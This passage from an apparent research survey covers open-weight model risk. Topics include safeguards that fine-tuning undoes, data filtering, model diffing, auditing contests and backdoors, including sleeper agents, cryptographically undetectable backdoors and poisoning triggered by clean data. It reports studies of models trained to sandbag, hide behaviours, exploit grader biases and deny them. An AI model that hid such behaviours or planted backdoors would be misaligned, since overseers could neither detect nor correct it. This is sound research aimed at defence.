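GLM-5.2 further complicates the comparison because the two scores don't show whether attackers could have trained it to GLM-5.3's level themselves. If they could have, the release of GLM-5.3 mostly saved them that work. If not, the release gave them an ability they couldn't have developed on their own.

### How small steps accumulate

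The usual reply to the marginal-risk argument is that many small increases can add up to a large one. If $c_n$ is the ability of the best open model after the $n$-th release, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (c_n - c_{n-1}) = c_N - c_0$$

Limiting how much each release can add does not limit the total increase over many releases. A rule might allow any release that scores no more than 10 points above the best existing open model on ExploitBench. If that model were GLM-5.2, at 24.4%, Kimi K3 would pass with 32.2%, and GLM-5.3 would fail because it scored 22.2 points higher than GLM-5.2. But if three developers had each added 7.4 points in turn, all three would have passed, and the last would have matched GLM-5.3, though each developer could truthfully have said that its own release changed little.

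Wallace and colleagues accept this point and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little risk.

A supporter of the marginal risk approach can answer that defences improve over the same period. If software owners use each new model to find and fix flaws, a later model with a higher score may do no more damage than an earlier one. This is plausible for widely used software whose makers issue updates quickly, but less so for equipment that nobody maintains or for biology, where nobody can send out an update to protect people from a pathogen.

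### Evidence for a release decision

Someone who judges releases by marginal risk would want the same worst-case evaluation, done with equal effort, of the new model and the best models already available. They would also want trials comparing people who attempt a task with the new model to people who use only existing tools, since a higher test score may not lead to more successful attacks. They would need to know how much help attackers can actually get from closed models. If the new model adds little on all these measures, they would release it even if it is highly capable.

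Someone who judges by absolute risk would set a level that no open model should exceed, and would not raise it when competitors release new models. They would then want a worst-case result far enough below that level to allow for what later teams might achieve. GLM-5.3 gives one indication of the margin needed. The same base model gained 30 points on ExploitBench in two months, so a margin of 10 or 20 points would not have been enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai developed with Concordia AI, argues that developers should set more cautious triggers for open models than for closed ones when they test abilities before release.

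The two views would often lead to the same decision. A weak model that resembles ten others passes both tests, and a model far ahead of all available tools and close to the limit fails both. The results differ for a model that is dangerous in absolute terms but only slightly better than what people can already download. More testing can't settle that case, because the question is whether a developer is responsible for the total danger or only for what its own model adds.

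Under the absolute view, a developer whose model lacks the necessary margin has to keep the weights closed or make the model harder to adapt for harmful uses. Wallace and colleagues expect this situation to become common, since even small open models may reach High if progress continues at its current pace.

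## Limits meant to survive fine-tuning

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to make it hard to repurpose, either by suppressing a dangerous ability or by never teaching it. The model may fail the same test questions either way, but the two methods differ in tamper resistance, which is how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo the limit.

### Suppressed or never taught

Suppose a model's ability to answer the $i$-th of 1,000 dangerous questions is

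$$f_i = g\,k_i$$

where $k_i$ is its knowledge of that answer and $g$ is a gate shared by all of them. In the suppressed version, every $k_i$ is 1 and the gate is 0. In the untaught version, the gate is 1 and every $k_i$ is 0. Both score zero on all 1,000 questions.

Now someone trains each version on only the first question, in small steps, until its output for that question reaches 1. In the suppressed version, $g$ rises to about 0.79 and $k_1$ to about 1.27. The other 999 outputs therefore rise from 0 to 0.79, although the training included none of those questions. In the untaught version, $g$ rises to about 1.27 and $k_1$ to about 0.79, and the other 999 outputs stay at zero. One example is thus enough to nearly restore the suppressed version, whereas the untaught version has to learn every answer from a trainer who already has them.

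Ordinary safety training resembles the gate, since it mostly changes how a reply begins. The methods below try to reach the knowledge itself.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that has already acquired it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested one of the stronger ones, circuit breaking. It adds LoRA corrections at several layers and trains them with two aims. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the new one, the loss is roughly

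$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|h' - h\|^2}_{\text{harmless text}} + \underbrace{\max(0,\ \cos(h', h))}_{\text{dangerous text}}$$

The first term keeps activations on harmless text unchanged. The second makes activations on dangerous text perpendicular to the old ones, so they have no component in the old direction for later layers to use.

In tests without tampering, this safeguard worked about as well as leaving the dangerous material out of pretraining. But the suppressed knowledge quickly came back when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. So a user could undo the safeguard by accident.

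Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone even the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, so circuit breaking is not unusually weak.

### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer could simulate the fine-tuning that undoes a safeguard and train the model to withstand it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call their version of this TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune for, say, 500 steps, but can't spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost, because anyone who could spend that much could train a model without safeguards.

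TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as circuit breaking, and then runs two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the current weights $\Phi$ and fine-tunes it on dangerous material for several steps, which gives the attacked weights $\Phi' = \Phi + \delta$. The outer loop measures how well the safeguard has survived in $\Phi'$ and adjusts the original $\Phi$ so that the same attack would achieve less. The whole objective is

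$$\min_{\Phi}\;\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}(\Phi + \delta)\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\Phi)$$

where the average is over a set of simulated attacks and the second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The outer loop needs to know how a change in $\Phi$ affects the loss after the attack. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\Phi}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}(\Phi + \delta(\Phi)) = \Big(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \Phi}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}(\Phi')$$

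The term $\partial\delta/\partial\Phi$ describes how the attacker's path would change if it started from different weights, and calculating it takes a great deal of computation. TAR leaves it out, in effect treating the attack as a fixed shift of the weights.

The results depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}$. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacked model's error on dangerous text as large as possible. The model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. The error on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. This has no upper limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few very bad predictions can produce a very large value. They switched to maximising entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens.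 With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

They tested the result against up to 26 attacks with different learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and did far better than 12 earlier safeguards. They had added some of the attacks because those attacks broke earlier versions of the method, which is good practice but also suggests that another attack might break the final version.

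Other researchers got worse results with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it, citing studies by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) that found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other people attack them, even the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

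The objective above helps explain why, because it averages over the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and the attacker can use a different one. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks, and that changing even one setting can decide whether an attack works. Training against a wider variety might help, but testing every combination of settings would be impractical. There may also be a limit to how deeply any method applied after pretraining can remove knowledge.

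### Filtering the pretraining data

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, after removing documents about weapons-relevant biology from some of the training sets.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. It keeps those that score below a threshold and removes the others. The run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the second stage used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

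O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that skips the second stage and removes everything the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. They saw no loss of general ability on standard tests, though such tests might not detect every side effect.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46%, so they had to revise the test first. On a version that asked the model to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

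They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking withstood. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had undone circuit breaking, taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. Filtering therefore protects much better against accidental damage, since a clinic's patient letters are unlikely to contain what the filter removed.

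O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about the subject. This didn't help and often raised the model's score, perhaps because even false text about biology made it better at guessing.

### The price of putting it back

The 300 million tokens in ten thousand steps are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues had trained the models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes close to ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable data.

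An attacker's main obstacle may be data rather than computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more for very little money. But the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover deliberately harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, though nobody has established how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

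Protein models show what happens when the filtered-out data is easy to get. They learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data that left them out, then fine-tuned the second group on the missing sequences.

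The filter worked, especially in larger models. Between the smallest and the largest size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But most of the lost performance at the largest size was on retroviruses, and there was almost no loss for some other virus families.

Recovery was cheap, at $47 to $79 for the largest model, and took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it used less than half a per cent of the computation used in pretraining. The cost rose with model size, so a much larger model would cost more, but these protein models are far smaller than the leading language models and people usually release them with open weights.

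GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. It adds that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill, and that coding agents could reduce this obstacle. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the protein study, says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. On this evidence, filtering justifies a release only to the extent that the missing data is hard to find.

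### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the filtered subject, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking interferes with any processing of the subject.

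The two methods complement each other, and using both also made the model more resistant to attacks that used example questions or altered its activations. But no defense tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the abstract.

It's unclear how much this gap matters. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where the hard part may be working out which of 50 papers to trust and how to combine them. Human experts search their field better than novices do, and a filtered model may search like a novice. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

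The gap may help explain why filtering seems to have done little for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous documents from the pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues cite the worst-case study as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. In that study, Wallace and colleagues let the model browse the web during its biology training, so it could look up what the filter had removed. The filter may also have missed too much, or a more capable model may need less material to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes the two results hard to compare. *Deep Ignorance* is the cleaner experiment, but its models were weak for their size and had no training as assistants, so gpt-oss may be closer to what developers will face.

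### Removable weights and distillation

Filtering withholds the knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. Another approach confines the knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete. Maiwald and colleagues cite work on this by Cloud and colleagues (2024), Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues (2026).

In a simple version, the developer divides the weights into a general part $\Phi_g$ and a removable part $\Phi_r$. On ordinary text, training proceeds as usual. On text that a filter has flagged, the training program discards the gradient for $\Phi_g$ and updates only the other part:

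$$\Delta\Phi_g = 0, \qquad \Delta\Phi_r = -\,\eta\,\nabla_{\Phi_r} L$$

The developer can give trusted users the full model through a closed service and publish a copy with $\Phi_r$ set to zero. Both models come from one training run, whereas filtering would need two runs.

The published copy should be much like a filtered model to anyone who downloads it, because the deleted weights are not in the file. The downloader would have to teach the model the subject again. The protection still depends on accurate flagging and on the full version never leaking.

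Distillation can bring a developer closer to removing an ability rather than only suppressing it. The developer first suppresses the ability in an existing model, then trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate that model's answers. In the invented model above, the answers to dangerous questions are all zero, so they contain no information about the knowledge $k_i$ behind the closed gate, and the new network should not learn it.

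Starting the student from random weights matters because a fine-tuned copy of the original model would already contain the knowledge. The random start also makes subliminal learning unlikely, since that generally requires the teacher and student to share a starting model.

O'Brien and colleagues describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025) as a proof of concept for this approach. The models in that work had at most 500 million weights, and the attacks on them lasted no more than 500 steps. Training a new network also takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, although a developer that already distils its large models into smaller ones could add the suppression step before distilling.

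### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot removed training data to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily as training continued after pretraining, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the mid-training data, the selected text used after the main part of pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

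Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code an attacker chooses. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

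The comparison between 90.5% and 81.0% is valuable because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts makes the difference look smaller than it would with one. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 54% without the removal and 43% with it.

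About five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained after Moonshot removed the security material it could identify. The version without the removal was 57.2 points better than K3, and the released model was 47.7 points better. Some of the remaining gain may come from security material the company missed. But K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning in other subjects, which may have improved its hacking indirectly, as general training may have done for GLM-5.3.

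The figures don't measure tamper resistance, because they describe the model as released. Neither Maier nor Constantin reports a test of how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. The model also builds on the same base as K3, so Moonshot did not keep the subject out of training from the beginning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues did. Even if nobody could reverse the removal, the model would still solve four-fifths of the tasks.

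Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, rather than to make the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outside testing broadly fits this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found K3.1 Pro level with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. But K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to reach that level, even after the removal.

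### Knowledge, dispositions and skills

The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and those in *Deep Ignorance* probably differ so much because they concern different kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A model can't easily infer the details of a laboratory procedure from unrelated text, so if the few documents that contain those details are missing, someone has to supply the information again.

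A disposition, such as a willingness to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can learn what abuse is from court reports or novels, and a few examples can then teach it to be abusive. Similarly, one example was enough to open the gate in the invented model.

Filtering toxic or otherwise harmful text out of training data can even backfire. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes less robust to hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues then tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

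Skills with both good and bad uses are even harder to filter out, because the documents that teach them are the ones the developer most wants to keep. Finding a way to break into a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it, so filtering out everything that helps with hacking would also remove much of what makes the model useful. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, with hacking and cyberdefence as their example.

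Even for scientific knowledge, the filter may have to be broad. Casper and colleagues judge from the studies so far that removing an entire field can be durable, but removing a niche topic isn't. The model can presumably fill in much of what is missing from neighbouring material. A developer therefore has to choose between a narrow filter that may not last and a broad one that also removes useful science. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, which releases such models itself, describes using data curation to reduce specialised dangerous knowledge as an active research question rather than an established solution.

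### Certifying that an ability is absent

Nobody can yet inspect a model's finished weights and confirm that an ability is gone, which makes all these methods harder to judge. Sparse autoencoders can miss rare features, so finding none for a pathogen doesn't show that the model knows nothing about it. Knowing what went into the training data isn't enough either, because filters miss some documents, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear when a model can piece together a dangerous ability from innocuous documents.

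Developers have to rely on attacks instead. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model's resistance to many different kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour. Such resistance is better evidence than a refusal, but attacks, like any worst-case evaluation, give only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge of their own.

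O'Brien and colleagues published models that could still help researchers develop a way to inspect weights directly. One was trained on unfiltered data, others were trained on data with the dangerous material removed, and some versions have circuit breaking. Researchers therefore know which models learned the subject, which they can't know for most released models. They could test whether an interpretability tool can distinguish a model whose knowledge is suppressed from one that never had it, without fine-tuning either. O'Brien and colleagues found little research on how such models differ internally.

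## Finding hidden changes in a derivative

Someone who downloads a derivative usually has only its maker's description of what the fine-tuning changed. If the original model is also available, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to get the exact difference, $\Delta\Phi$. Some derivatives come as a LoRA file that contains only this difference. But the difference is a list of millions or billions of numbers, each of which can affect many behaviours. It doesn't show whether the maker taught the model tax law, weakened its refusals or did both.

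Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, suggest that this may be easier than explaining a whole model. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so it should change the model less.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. The researcher runs the same text through both and records their activations at the same layer, $h^A$ for the original and $h^B$ for the derivative. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths $f_j$. Each model has its own set of directions for rebuilding its activations from that list:

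$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j\,(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|)$. If only the derivative uses a feature, the feature's direction in the original should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^B\| - \|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|,\, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

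A value of 1 means the feature appears only in the derivative, 0 means it appears only in the original, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

The penalty can create false differences. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the derivative and 0.2 in the original, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Leaving the feature out of the original adds a squared error of 0.04. Including it removes that error but adds a penalty of 0.1. Training therefore sets the original's direction to zero, and the feature looks new even though both models have it.

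The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two, one for each model. If both halves are active on the same text, the total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so the penalty does not steer training toward the correct description, the single feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each supposedly new feature best fitted the original's activations, then did the same for the derivative's. If a feature is really new, the first multiple should be close to zero. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The ordinary crosscoder listed 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. When they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch,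 most of the chat-only features passed. These included features for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences, such as "When were you scared?"

Even the better crosscoder captured only part of the change. Its features, used to convert the original model's activations into those of the chat model, closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now responds to different text. This is a serious limitation when checking refusals, because a derivative might keep its feature for harmful requests but activate it less often.

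### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A simpler method requires no auxiliary network. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^B_j(x_i) - h^A_j(x_i)\big)$$

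Averaging over many passages reveals a shift too small to see in any one of them. Suppose fine-tuning raises one entry of the activation by 0.5 on every passage and also changes it by a random amount, typically about 5. Over 10,000 passages, the random part averages to about 0.05, while the constant shift is still 0.5.

To interpret the average, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat words and looked at which words came out. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. With the average added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

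They then gave these readings to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for each of 33 models. The models had between 1 and 32 billion weights and had learned things such as false facts, bad advice or a preference for cats.

| What the agent had | Found the broad purpose | Scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
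| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by always representing baking, whatever the text. They tested this by restoring the original model's activations along the direction of the average difference. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, as expected, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

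Mixing in ordinary data weakens the traces because a constant baking signal makes predictions about other subjects worse. The model predicts better if it represents baking only when the text is about baking. Adding just one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad topic. But mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

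The 91% is therefore a poor guide to what an inspector would find in typical derivatives. The same method found little or no trace of broad chat training and only partial traces of more realistic training for a particular field.

### Auditing contests

People can also investigate a derivative by talking to it. To test how well this works, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if at least one guess was right.

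The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced.

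Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they used example conversations, the tool helped much less, and hardly at all after they applied the stronger of their two methods for training the model not to confess. Most people fine-tune on examples, so the harder case is probably closer to a real derivative. The agent also knew there was something to find, which someone downloading a model doesn't.

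Human investigators have had trouble too. In an auditing game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team trained models to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The blue team tried ten detection methods, and none reliably identified the sandbagging models.

### Models that report their own changes

Another approach is to train the derivative to describe what its fine-tuning changed. Goel and colleagues (2025) built a LoRA adapter for this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, but it did not generalise to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Introspection Adapters* with larger models and more varied training.

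They started by fine-tuning several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. If copy $i$ has the weight change $\Delta_i$, they trained a single adapter $A$, shared by all the copies, to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P_{\Phi_0 + \Delta_i + A}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and $y_i$ is a correct description of that copy's behaviour. A further round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. Anyone can then add the adapter to a new derivative of the same model and ask it the same questions.

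On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

The adapter has also worked where other methods struggle. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in code and to behave normally otherwise. In seven of them, the adapter revealed the willingness to help with harmful requests at least once, though its answers never mentioned the code. On the sandbagging models from the British game, 33.0% of its answers reported some kind of sandbagging, but 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that weren't sandbagging did too. A single report is therefore weak evidence.

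The adapter can also reveal a model's habits without revealing the reason for them. One model had been trained to exploit the biases of a system that scored its answers, and had 52 related habits. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 for the model alone, but it never revealed that the aim was to exploit those biases.

Somebody had deliberately planted the behaviours in all these models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental changes in 213 real derivatives from Hugging Face. They compared each derivative with its original on 1,523 safety prompts, then trained adapters to identify whether it had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapters generalised to derivatives and categories not seen in training. Results were generally better when the adapter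 received the original's output and the fine-tuning update separately at each layer. This could be a cheap first check for a clinic that wants to know whether its fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, but training the adapter requires full safety tests on many other derivatives.

### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Barez and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such training and adversarial testing can fail against deception.

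Researchers have since found ways to detect some behaviours of this kind without knowing the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on open examples of the behaviour they are looking for, but let only a small random share of the adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere with less training. Their measure is

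$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after training a fraction } p \text{ of the numbers}}{\text{behaviour after training all of them}}$$

They tested this on five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. After limited training on 5% of the numbers, each model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did.

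The method also works on behaviour that nobody planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours.

The inspector still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, and have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

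An inspector who has examples of the trigger may be able to work out the general rule. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels in poisoned training data. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, an inspector with 1,000 such examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises it too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker failed to install the rules that the inspector couldn't learn.

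Kaneko's result doesn't show how to get the examples or detect a backdoor. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, which anyone publishing a derivative can do.

### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

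One version uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves as before. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. But this version is not designed to hide the checking mechanism from someone who reads the weights.

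Another version stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

in which the vectors $g_i$ are random and training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker picks a secret key $s$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, so that $g_i \cdot s$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn. For example, if $g_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and adding the key changes it to −0.81. Every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

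The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's vectors from truly random ones. This assumption is reasonable because an efficient solution to that problem would also solve lattice problems that post-quantum cryptography relies on. If the assumption holds, no efficient inspection of the finished network can reveal the backdoor.

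The theorem covers only this kind of network and a similar one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. An inspector of such a network knows the distribution of clean weights, and the attacker has to match it. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained language model's weights, so the proof doesn't carry over to those models. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive if training also changed the random layer.

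Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planting backdoors in networks with many layers. With suitable dimensions, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell these networks from clean ones. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The first layer still has to be random and untrained, and the other layers have to meet a condition on how strongly they stretch or shrink differences between their inputs. The paper also describes a method that works on language models in theory but is far too inefficient to use, and a 2026 construction for pretrained image classifiers. Nobody has proved that ordinary open-weight language models are safe from such backdoors.

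### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

An attacker may not need cryptography to get past a check of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 training examples contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the combined set answered 72.0% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and still answered everyone else in English.

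The effect wasn't limited to subliminal learning:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
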